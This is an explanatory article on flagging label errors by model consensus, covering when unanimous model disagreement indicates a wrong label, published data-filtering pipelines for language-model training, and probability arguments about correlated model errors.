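# Flagging label errors by model consensus when the models may be wrong

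## What it means when every model disagrees with a label

Supervised machine learning uses examples that come with a recorded answer, called the label. Some labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes or disagree, hand-written labelling rules give wrong answers, or answers scraped from the web contain errors. Millions of items are too many to recheck by hand, so engineers often use models to check them. They run several models on each item and, when every model's answer differs from the label (a unanimous failure), delete the item or change its label. This rule is called a consensus filter, and it rests on the assumption that when all the models disagree with a label, the label is wrong.

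A label can still be correct when every model disagrees with it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked several major language models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. If a dataset labelled this question "drive", a consensus filter built from those three models would delete the example. A filter that rewrites labels would do worse by changing the label to "walk".

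Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of expert-written academic questions. Its organisers admitted a short-answer question only if every model they tested got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, in case it had guessed. One of the short-answer questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. But laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, theory predicts that it is a solid, and published figures for the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. In this case, the label is more likely to be wrong than the models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, argued in July 2025 that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The organisers later checked a similar subset themselves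 and put expert disagreement at about 18%.

An engineer who sees only the label and the model answers marked wrong can't tell whether the label or the models are mistaken.

### Why every model can fail the same item

Engineers build these filters to catch wrong labels, and on some data wrong labels are the main reason every model disagrees with a label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset that assigns each photograph one of 1,000 classes. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the label on 1,892 images. Guo checked the labels using another project's re-annotation of the whole set. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of the 1,892 images, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set.

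Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects that each have an ImageNet class. If a photograph of a desk has the label "mouse" and the models answer "keyboard", both answers are valid. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, show how hard it is to define a label error for such items. If each input has exactly one true answer, an item is mislabelled when its label differs from that answer. If several answers each have some probability of being right, someone has to pick a threshold and call a label wrong when its true probability falls below it. In their example, one answer has a probability of 99% and the label records the other, with 1%, which most thresholds would count as an error. They add that this definition may suit some uses badly, for instance where the rare cases are the ones that matter.

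Scoring can also mark models wrong when their answers agree in substance with the label. A program that compares character strings will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". Phan and colleagues used a model as judge for Humanity's Last Exam partly so that equivalent formats would count. A similar problem arises when a dataset accepts only one answer. Guo found that for 71% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, at least one classifier had named something the annotators saw in the picture.

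Hard items have correct labels, but the models usually get them wrong. Only 11% of the images in Guo's set were clear cases of a hard item, with one object, a correct label, and no classifier naming anything present. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) lists three common reasons why an item is hard for a classifier. The training data may hold few items like it, it may look unlike the rest of its class, or it may lie close to the boundary between two classes. The paper also explains that a network in training has high error and low confidence on both hard and mislabelled items, and learns both late, so a filter that relies on any of these signs confuses the two.

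Some hard items are also counterintuitive, meaning that models tend towards the same wrong answer. In the car wash question, for example, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake on a version with a distance of 50 metres. It attributes the mistake to the number in the question, which leads the models to work out the best way to cover a short distance and overlook the purpose of the trip. Filters can mistake such items for errors. Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003) had already remarked that many filters in effect remove outliers, which include "surprising correct data" as well as errors.

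The models' answers partly reveal why they all disagree with a label. When a question is too hard for them and allows many possible answers, their guesses should scatter. If the label is wrong and the models are competent, they will agree on the true answer. But on a counterintuitive item, they will agree on the same tempting wrong answer even though the label is correct. An engineer should therefore expect convergent failure, where the models reject the label and settle on the same replacement, in both of these last two cases, which call for opposite treatment.

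Whether models all fail an item can also depend on the prompt. Jo ran the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a bare prompt, the model never got it right. With instructions to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time, and with the fullest prompt, 100%. A follow-up on the newer Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), got 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same reasoning instructions alone, but none out of 20 when they were inside a longer production prompt. Whether a consensus filter flagged this item would therefore depend on the prompt its builders used.

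### What a label is in different kinds of data

In classification, the label is a class, such as a breed of dog or a type of land cover. According to George and colleagues, these labels come from paid crowds of annotators, rules that experts write once and apply to a whole dataset, and web searches that supply both the image and its label. In question answering, the label is an entry in an answer key, which may be a number, a phrase or the letter of an option. The scoring step matters more here because a phrase can be worded correctly in many ways.

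In preference data, each label records which of two responses to the same request an annotator judged better. Developers use these labels to train a language model towards the responses people favour. Often neither choice is objectively correct. If 70 people in 100 would choose the first response, a label favouring the second may be an honest minority view. Whether a filter should remove it depends on the threshold that George and colleagues describe.

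Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards uses labels less directly. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one, for example by comparing its final answer with a stored answer or by running its code against tests. An attempt that passes typically gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The stored answer or the set of tests is the label, and it affects the model only through the scores.

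An item's pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. When the stored answer is wrong, correct attempts get no reward, and training can reinforce only attempts that give the same wrong answer. When the pass rate is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Many common algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the group average, and if every reward is zero, every difference is zero too. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to drop an item that is never solved, whatever the cause, but they can't tell from the scores alone whether the stored answer was wrong or the model still had something to learn.

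### The two errors a filter can make

A filter can delete correctly labelled items and keep mislabelled ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are mislabelled, measures how well it avoids the first error. Recall, the share of mislabelled items that it flags, measures how well it avoids the second. A filter that flags very little can have high precision and poor recall, and one that flags half the dataset can have the reverse.

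The classic study of this trade-off is Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They were mapping land cover from satellite measurements, and their labels came from existing maps that agreed with one another on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface. They borrowed a method for handling outliers in regression, in which a statistician fits a model without a suspect point and then checks whether the point fits the model. Brodley and Friedl split the training data into four parts, trained three kinds of classifier on three of the parts, and used them to classify the fourth. They repeated this until every part had been classified by models that had not trained on it. The classifiers were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar known item) and a linear machine (which draws straight boundaries between classes). A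 majority filter discards an item when more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, while a consensus filter discards it only when all of them do.

To measure both kinds of error, they needed to know which labels were wrong, so they mislabeled some examples themselves. They asked experts which classes people confuse, such as bare ground and shrubs, and swapped labels within those pairs at rates from 5% to 40%. These are the consensus filter's results on the land-cover data at the 5% rate. The counts are averages over ten runs, so they are not whole numbers.

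| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter discards | 91.9 | 173.6 | 265.5 |
| Filter keeps | 14.4 | 2,783.1 | 2,797.5 |

The filter caught 91.9 of the 106.3 planted errors, a recall of 86%. It discarded 265.5 labels in total, so its precision was 35%. All three classifiers had contradicted every discarded label, yet by this count about two thirds of those labels were correct. The count somewhat understates the filter's precision, because Brodley and Friedl treated only the planted errors as errors, and maps that disagree so much surely contained others.

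They repeated the experiment on four more datasets: credit applications, two sets of outdoor images and a record of bush fires. Precision and recall, worked out from their counts at the 5% rate, look like this:

| Dataset | Consensus: precision | Consensus: recall | Majority: precision | Majority: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Land cover | 35% | 86% | 18% | 95% |
| Credit approval | 30% | 53% | 19% | 78% |
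| Road images | 27% | 76% | 17% | 86% |
| Outdoor scenes | 69% | 90% | 36% | 95% |
| Fire severity | 4% | 73% | 3% | 92% |

On every dataset, the consensus filter deleted fewer correct items but missed more errors. It also caught a smaller share of the errors as their number grew. When errors were planted at a rate of 40%, it kept two thirds of the mislabelled land-cover items.

Brodley and Friedl then trained classifiers on the filtered data. At moderate and high error rates, the majority filter usually worked better, and they concluded that on these datasets keeping mislabelled items did more harm than losing correctly labelled ones. With errors planted at a 20% rate, a nearest-neighbour classifier for land cover scored 76.5% with no filter, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter. They advised using a majority filter where data are plentiful and a consensus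 filter where they are scarce.

They acknowledged that a correct item that breaks the general rule, which they called an exception, can look just like an error. They hoped that among several different learning algorithms at least one would learn the exception, because a consensus filter keeps an item if even one classifier agrees with its label. This works only to the extent that the classifiers make different mistakes. If they err independently, the chance that all of them miss a correct item is the product of their separate chances, but if they all err on the same items, three classifiers protect no better than one. On the land-cover data, a filter that used only the nearest-neighbour classifier discarded 18% of the correct items. Three independent classifiers with that rate would together have discarded about 0.6%, but the consensus filter discarded 6%. Errors already present in the maps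 may account for part of the gap, and shared mistakes are the most likely explanation for the rest.

The most worrying case is the fire data, in which each item was a day labeled from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe), and the task was to predict the label from weather and drought readings. Before Brodley and Friedl had added any label errors, the majority filter cut the days with a fire from 972 to 49, which left almost no examples of fires to learn from. A decision tree's measured accuracy still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, because it had learned to predict "no fire" nearly every time and roughly 70% of the test days had no fire. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the readings could not distinguish the grades of fire, or that the grades were too subjective to learn.

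A consensus filter raises two questions: what fraction of the items it discards are correctly labeled, and whether a model trained without those items is worse at something that matters. Brodley and Friedl could measure the first because they had a list of the planted errors, which someone filtering a real dataset doesn't have.

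## What published training pipelines throw away

Several language model developers have published their rules for filtering training data. Most sample many attempts from one model instead of one attempt from each of several models. If no attempt matches the stored answer, the item counts as never solved for that model and number of attempts.

### Mistral's filters for maths and code

In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral describes how it built its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Mistral started with 699,000 maths problems, each with a stored final answer. It removed proofs and multi-part questions, which a program can't easily mark, and reworded multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. That left 501,000 problems.

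Filtering by difficulty then cut the set to 38,000. Mistral did this in four steps:

1. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an existing model, Mistral Large 2, and removed the problems that this model never solved or solved at a high rate.
2. It used the remaining problems to train a stronger model, with 24 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. This model served only to grade the data.
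3. It went back to the whole original set and sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the new grader. Again it removed the easiest problems and those the grader never solved.
4. It removed any remaining problem on which most of the 16 solutions gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

Mistral added the second, stronger grader because it thought Mistral Large 2 alone would likely have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable. A still stronger model might solve some of the problems that the second grader failed. Mistral doesn't report how many problems the second pass recovered, which would have given a rough idea of how many more a third pass might recover.

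Only step 4 targets wrong labels. The grader had already solved every remaining problem at least once, and the rule can remove a problem even when seven of the 16 solutions match the key, if the other nine agree on a different answer. Mistral reasoned that a key is more likely to be wrong when the model repeatedly reaches the same conflicting answer. But all 16 votes come from one model, which can give the same wrong answer to a counterintuitive problem in most of its attempts.

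For programming, Mistral gathered contest problems with solutions and tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. It ran every solution on every test and dropped the test if the outputs disagreed too much. If they agreed well enough but no solution passed, it assumed that the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common one. For example, if a test expects 8, and 40 of 50 solutions print 7 while none prints 8, the test is changed to expect 7. This is often a sensible correction. But if all the solutions mishandle the same unusual input, the changed test will reward their mistake, whereas deleting the test would only have left the mistake unchecked.

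### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Developers also drop never-solved problems because training can't learn from them, whether or not the label is right. Mistral used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms that compare each attempt with its group's average. The attempt's reward minus that average is its advantage. A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. With the usual rewards of 1 and 0, groups of eight attempts give these values:

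| Result of eight attempts | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 pass, 6 fail | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 passes, 7 fail | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| All fail | 0 | – | 0 |
| All pass | 1 | 0 | – |

A group whose attempts all fail or all pass yields no gradient, so training can't use it to adjust the model, and the computing time spent on it is wasted.

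The same arithmetic shows when a wrong key does harm. Suppose the key says 15 and the right answer is 12. If all eight attempts give 12, they all fail and the model learns nothing. If one attempt slips and gives 15, its advantage is +0.875, while each of the seven correct attempts gets −0.125, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A wrong key that the model never matches therefore wastes computing time but does little other harm in this kind of training. The damage comes from wrong keys that the model sometimes matches, which Step 4 of Mistral's filter can catch but a rule that removes only never-solved problems can't.

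Mistral also drops groups with no gradient while assembling each training batch. ByteDance does the same for another reasoning model, described in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The problems behind these groups stay in the dataset, so the model can try them again after improving, which it couldn't do if they were deleted before training.

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sampled eight attempts from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at each of about 78,000 problems from open maths datasets. Each attempt was limited to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words). The model never solved 6.3% of the problems, or about 4,900. It solved 12.2% on some attempts and the rest on all eight. About 88% of the problems therefore gave no gradient, mostly because they were too easy.

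Many never-solved problems were solvable under other conditions. On a harder subset of 15,470 problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the never-solved share from 33.1% to 10.6%, so most of the failures at the lower limit were due more to running out of tokens than to wrong answer keys. Chance also played a part. Lu and colleagues gave the model eight more attempts at about 1,250 problems it had failed eight times out of eight, and it solved 9.5% of them at least once. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% has a 66% chance of going unsolved in eight attempts and a 44% chance in 16.

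They also studied 98 never-solved problems for which five other models had, between them, produced solutions matching the key. The best of the five solved 59 with one attempt per problem, so a filter relying on that run would have rejected 39 problems with keys that appear sound. When gpt-oss-120b was shown a simpler related problem with its solution, it solved 78 of the 98 at least once. The problems were hard, but the model was close to being able to solve most of them.

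### How other developers treat unsolved problems

Gao, Wang and colleagues (*Closing the Data Loop*, 2026) used their data-evaluation platform, OpenDataArena, to build a maths dataset for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. From 3.3 million usable problems, they kept the 815,300 that a small model, Qwen3-8B, failed on all four attempts. They then gave a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, five attempts at each and kept only the problems it solved at least once. This second filter removed 355,700 problems, or 44%.

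Gao and colleagues describe the removed problems as unsolvable, too difficult or ambiguous, but five failed attempts could equally result from a wrong key. Their first filter makes wrong keys more common among the remaining problems, because it discards every problem whose key the small model can match, and a small model will seldom match a wrong key. They still have a practical reason to drop problems that no model solves, because they train on model-written solutions whose answers match the key, and these problems have none.

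*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for Indian entrance exams, explicitly raises the problem of wrong answer keys. The researchers had found some in their company's question bank. They had a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, try each of 1.36 million questions once, then gave it four more attempts at those it missed and 16 more at those still unsolved. They accepted a key as soon as any attempt matched it, and dropped the 8% of questions, about 110,000, whose keys were never matched. This check is lenient for multiple-choice questions, because random guesses among four options have a 99.8% chance of matching any given key, right or wrong, at least once in 21 tries.

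They then tested the smaller model they meant to train, and saved the questions it failed all four times for the last phase of training, which used up to 128 attempts per question. Because a stronger model's answers had already matched the answer keys, they could keep hard questions that a filter based on the smaller model alone would have deleted.

Other developers try to repair unsolved problems. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, trained models on physics problems, many with diagrams, and sampled 72 attempts at each. They recognised that a pass rate of zero could mean that the problem required hard reasoning or that the question was malformed. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that each question matched its image and included all the necessary quantities, and reword unclear descriptions. They excluded any questions it couldn't repair. These checks didn't cover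 the answer key. Only a rule-based program marked the 72 attempts, so some problems may also have scored zero because the program rejected correct formulas written in an unexpected form.

Some filters remove more than the problems a model never solves. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) keeps a coding problem for the first stage of reinforcement learning if the model solves it in one to five of eight attempts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires at least two successes and two failures, so it also drops problems that the model solved once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), by contrast, removes only problems that the model always solves, and training shifts towards problems with lower pass rates over time.

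*UniDoc-RL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about documents. If a strong teacher model's answer differs from the reference, the pipeline excludes that item from fine-tuning but prioritizes it in reinforcement learning as a likely hard case. When the reference is wrong, this gives extra weight to an error. Gao and colleagues would have deleted an item with a similar result, and neither pipeline's rule includes a check of whether the item is hard or the reference is wrong.

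### Dropping and flipping preference labels

In preference data, the models that overrule a label are often reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million labelled pairs of responses and discarded 14 million.

The data went through two processing stages, and the first, smaller stage included all the pairs that people had originally labelled. In that stage, annotators verified some labels, and a group of language models relabelled other pairs after seeing similar pairs that the annotators had verified. The models could therefore overrule a person's original label.

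No one checked the labels in the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. A reward model agrees with a label if it gives the preferred response the higher score, however small the difference. In one experiment they also reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained on those pairs. If a label records an honest minority view, reversing it replaces that view with the majority's.

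In the first stage, by contrast, Liu and colleagues had labels that annotators had verified, so when the reward model contradicted one, they took the model to be wrong and looked for up to eight similar pairs to add to its training data.

### What the reports leave out

Most of the missing information is about the discarded items. Mistral's difficulty filter removed 463,000 maths problems, but *Magistral* gives only the total, not how many were too easy, how many the grader never solved, or how many had a key that most solutions contradicted. It also doesn't describe anyone reading a sample of them. Rastogi and colleagues don't estimate how many of their 110,000 rejected questions had wrong keys, and Luo and colleagues don't say how many problems they repaired or excluded.

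ByteDance came closest to having the answer. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes how it suspected an answer key when strong models contradicted the key with highly consistent answers or after very little reasoning. The car-wash question could plausibly meet either test. Human experts then checked the suspect keys, so ByteDance must have learned how many were wrong, but it didn't publish the number.

Good scores for a finished model don't fill this gap, because they reflect the whole training recipe. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) separately tested ways of filtering model-written answers, and none brought a significant improvement.

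Without a human check, a filter can also turn a model's own errors into labels. The training framework in *DE-Venus* (2026) can replace a stored label with the answer the model gives most often. The new answer must stay the same over recent training, become more frequent, and beat the old label by a set margin. These conditions guard against brief fluctuations, but a mistake that the model makes more and more consistently would satisfy them.

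*Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) is unusual in reporting a human check. Its curators had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 independently review undergraduate science questions with four options. When both models chose the same option and it differed from the key, the curators changed the key. When both found no option right and derived the same answer, the curators replaced the text of the keyed option with that answer. Human checkers rated the curation 99.3% accurate on average. This is encouraging for relabelling by two strong models, but in other pipelines weaker models sort much of the data, and they work on harder problems than these undergraduate questions.

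## How much unanimous failure proves: the probability argument

The precision of a consensus filter is the probability that a label is wrong, given that every model disagrees with it. Bayes' rule gives this probability from three numbers: the share of labels in the dataset that are wrong, the rate at which all the models disagree with a wrong label, and the rate at which they all disagree with a correct one.

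In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, 5% are mislabelled. The models unanimously fail 95% of the mislabelled items and 3% of the rest.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every model disagrees | 475 | 285 | 760 |
| At least one model agrees | 25 | 9,215 | 9,240 |
| All items | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter flags 760 items, of which 475 are mislabelled, so its precision is 62.5%. In symbols:

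P(label wrong | all fail) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.625

Before anyone looks at the votes, the odds that a label is wrong are 1 to 19. Unanimous failure is about 32 times as likely on a mislabelled item as on a correct one (0.95 / 0.03), so it raises the odds to about 32 to 19. This factor of 32, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. For Brodley and Friedl's land-cover filter, the ratio was only about 15 and the starting odds were about 1 to 28, which explains its 35% precision.

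Unanimous failure is weaker evidence of a label error in a cleaner dataset. If only 1% of the 10,000 labels are wrong and the two failure rates stay the same, the filter flags 95 mislabelled items and 297 correct ones, so its precision falls to 24%. Repeated filtering has the same problem. After the first filter has removed its 760 items, only 25 of the remaining 9,240 labels are wrong. If a new pool of models had the same two failure rates on the remaining items, it would flag about 300 of them, of which only 24 would be mislabelled.

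### The price of assuming independence

The 3% is the hardest of the three numbers to know, because measuring it requires labels that someone has already verified. Calculating it from the models' individual error rates can underestimate it if the calculation assumes that the models err independently. Suppose each of five models errs on 20% of correctly labelled items. If their errors were independent, all five would err together on 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of those items, or about three in 9,500. The filter would then flag 475 mislabelled items and three correct ones, a precision of over 99%. If the true rate is 3%, the precision is 62.5%, and an engineer who deletes every flagged item loses 285 correct ones instead of the expected three.

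Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple model of shared failure that shows how such a gap can arise. On a fixed share of items, s, every model errs. On the rest, each model errs independently at a rate a. The chance that all m models err is then

s + (1 − s) × aᵐ

As m grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. With s at 3% and a at 17.5%, each model errs on 20% of items overall, as before. The table compares this pool with an independent one on the dataset with 5% wrong labels, holding the failure rate on mislabelled items at 95%.

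| Models | All err, if independent | Precision | All err, with 3% shared | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 56% | 6.0% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% | 3.5% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 99.4% | 3.02% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | over 99.99% | 3.00% | 62.5% |

Going from three models to ten barely lowers the rate of unanimous failure in the second pool. Real pools can also have a rate that stays above some minimum however many models are added. Chen ran 67 language models on 330 competition maths problems, and no model matched the answer key on 17 of them (5.2%). Wrong answer keys would raise that figure just as hard problems do.

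Measuring how often pairs of models err together isn't enough to tell how often they all do. In the pool with 3% shared failures, the error correlation between any two models is only about 0.12, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, but all five models fail together 94 times as often as independence predicts. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise figures can't determine the rate at which all of them fail. For example, two pools of three models might each label four items. In the first pool, each model fails alone on a different one of the first three items, and all three fail on the fourth. In the second, each pair of models fails together on a different one of the first three items, and no model fails on the fourth. In both pools, every model fails on two items and every pair shares one failure, but all three models fail together on a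 quarter of the items in the first pool and on none in the second.

For the same reason, it's risky to convert a pool of models into an "effective" number of independent ones and then multiply their error rates. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language-model judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, but they warn that this figure doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. By their formula, the five models in the table count as 3.3. Raising 20% to the power of 3.3 gives an all-wrong rate of about 0.5%, but the true rate is 3%.

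### When the models agree on a different answer

So far the calculation has used only the fact that every model disagrees with the label. Some filters also check what the models answer instead, and flag an item only when all the models give the same answer. This is an improvement when the models are guessing. If five models guess independently among ten equally likely wrong answers, they all choose the same one once in 10,000 times.

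Requiring the models to agree on the same wrong answer helps more when a question has more options. On a four-option question, five models guessing at random among the three wrong options all pick the same one once in 81 times, and three models do so once in nine. A yes-or-no question, or a preference between two responses, has only one alternative to the label, so every unanimous failure is convergent and the extra condition adds nothing.

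Counterintuitive items are a harder case. Suppose that, of the 285 correctly labelled items the models unanimously failed, 200 were merely too hard and 85 were counterintuitive, and that the models agreed on a single answer for 80% of the mislabelled items, 80% of the counterintuitive ones and 2% of the too-hard ones.

| | Mislabelled | Merely too hard | Counterintuitive | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
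| Unanimous failure | 475 | 200 | 85 | 62.5% |
| Convergent failure | 380 | 4 | 68 | 84% |

Precision rises to 84%, nearly all of it from no longer flagging items on which the models gave different wrong answers. Mislabelled items outnumber counterintuitive ones by 5.6 to 1 in both rows. Convergence is equally likely on either kind of item, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help distinguish them. Requiring stronger agreement may not help either, because models agree more when a mistake is more tempting. If 1% of labels were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, only about half of the convergent failures would be mislabelled.

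If a filter replaces labels with the models' shared answer, and that answer is right on all 380 mislabelled items, the filter repairs 380 errors and introduces 72. The overall share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 1.9%, but this figure does not show that 68 of the 85 counterintuitive items now have the models' mistake as their recorded answer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate observers' error rates in patients' records when the right answers are unknown. The algorithm can start from provisional answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates against those answers, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Observers who often agree with the emerging consensus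 get more weight.

Estimating observers' error rates from their votes alone requires at least three observers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the votes of two observers supply three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each observer and the share of patients with the condition. With three observers, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* gives this argument for three observers, using patients whom three radiologists had assessed separately.

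The count works only if the observers' errors are independent given the true label, which is Dawid and Skene's central assumption. Under this assumption, an observer who votes at random is uncorrelated with the others, so a high correlation between two observers is a sign that both are accurate. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) point out in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that this inference fails completely when observers share errors. They also note a second assumption, that each observer's chance of error is the same for every item, which means no item can be harder than another.

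Estimating accuracy from agreement gives too high a figure when models share errors. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with the two answers equally common. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²), and working backwards from 68% correctly gives an accuracy of 80%. If half of each model's errors are shared, so that all three err together on 10% of the questions, any two agree on 82%. The same calculation then puts their accuracy at 90%, because it in effect counts the shared mistakes as correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found this on film reviews, where 51 of 78 pairs of models accepted the same false claims more often than the ceiling estimated with Dawid and Skene's method.

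Knowing each model's true error rates wouldn't be enough either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which tend to vote alike. Even with the right error rates, a calculation that treats the judges as independent picks a different label from one that accounts for the dependence.

Later methods relax the assumption that classifiers err independently. Jaffe and colleagues suppose that classifiers fall into groups, each learning from its own hidden "teacher". Classifiers in the same group can share errors, but the teachers err independently. Their algorithm finds the groups from patterns in the votes, so it doesn't treat votes from the same group as independent evidence. But the model doesn't account for mistakes that all the teachers share. If all the classifiers have a single teacher, the votes can be used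 to infer the teacher's labels, but they would fit equally well if those labels were the true ones.

Some methods can also test for dependence without labels. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) takes four classifiers three at a time and checks whether the four resulting sets of estimates are consistent. If they aren't, the surplus agreement may still come either from many easy items that the models all got right or from many counterintuitive ones that they all got wrong.

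*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) also assumes that more than half of the classifiers do better than chance. Some assumption like this is necessary, because the votes would look the same if every true answer were reversed and every accuracy were replaced by its complement, so that 90% became 10%. The assumption is usually safe for today's models on a dataset as a whole, but most of them do worse than chance on the counterintuitive items.

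### Two worlds with the same votes

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, every model agrees with the label on 950 and disagrees with it on the other 50. The models might be right every time, in which case 50 labels are wrong, or the labels might all be right, in which case the models share 50 mistakes. The labels and votes are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them must make the same decisions in both. If it deletes the 50 items as label errors, every deletion is correct in the first case and mistaken in the second. The votes also fit any mixture of the two, with some of the 50 labels wrong and the rest right. Assuming that the models are accurate doesn't rule out the second case, because they are 95% accurate even there.

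*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a general version. In its setting, several language models vote on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and their errors may depend on one another in any way. The fact could be whether a label is wrong, with each vote recording whether a model disagrees with the label. If every pattern of votes is as frequent among wrong labels as among right ones, the share of wrong labels has no effect on how often each pattern occurs overall, so the votes are compatible with any share from 0 to 100%.

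Nobody expects votes to be that uninformative, but ruling it out requires evidence about the models' accuracy. Assuming that models object to wrong labels at least as often as to right ones isn't enough, because the two rates could be equal. Collecting more votes doesn't help either. Under these assumptions, a procedure whose 95% confidence intervals are always valid must return the useless interval from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

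Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, find a similar limit for judges that give scores, such as the reward models used to overrule preference labels. They split each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part of its own. Averaging scores from more judges shrinks only the individual parts. Disagreement among judges also reflects only those parts, so it can be low while the shared error is large.

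Afrin and Shihab then prove that scores alone can't reveal the error that judges share. Suppose three judges give response A an average of 8 and response B an average of 6. A may really be better by two points, or B may be better by two points, with every judge overrating A by two and underrating B by two. The scores and the disagreement among the judges are the same in both cases. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average is also more likely to select a response that the judges jointly overrate. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected overstatement grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses.

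Comparing the judges with a better source can also mislead, because random errors in that source look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Likewise, wherever a supposedly verified label is wrong, all the accurate models appear to fail together. Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference sources whose errors are unrelated, and keeping only the part of the judges' apparent error that shows up against both. This worked in simulation. With real models, two reference judges from different model families ranked answers to school maths problems somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to rank open-ended responses in opposite orders (−0.21). A related guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of responses, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

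### What can break the tie

The most direct solution is to check some of the flagged items by a method the engineer has reason to trust. If a checker examines 100 of the 760 flagged items at random and finds 62 wrong labels, the filter's precision is probably between about 52% and 71%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show how to turn such a result into a statement about the whole dataset. If at least 52% of flagged labels are wrong and the filter flags 7.6% of the items, then at least about 4% of all labels are wrong. The sample should come from the flagged items because a random 100 from the whole dataset would contain only about three correctly labeled items that the models unanimously fail, too few to estimate how often that happens. Audits of this kind have found very different shares of wrong labels in different datasets, so one dataset's figure is a poor guide to another's.

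An audit estimates how many flagged labels are wrong, but not which ones. To decide a single item, an engineer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the models' shared habits. An exact check is best where one exists, such as substituting a solution back into its equation or measuring the object in the photograph. Otherwise, a second source can help if its errors have a different cause from those of the models and the original annotator. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives advisers who haven't communicated as an example of sources that may be nearly independent. A new annotator who sees the models' answer before judging the item doesn't fit that description.

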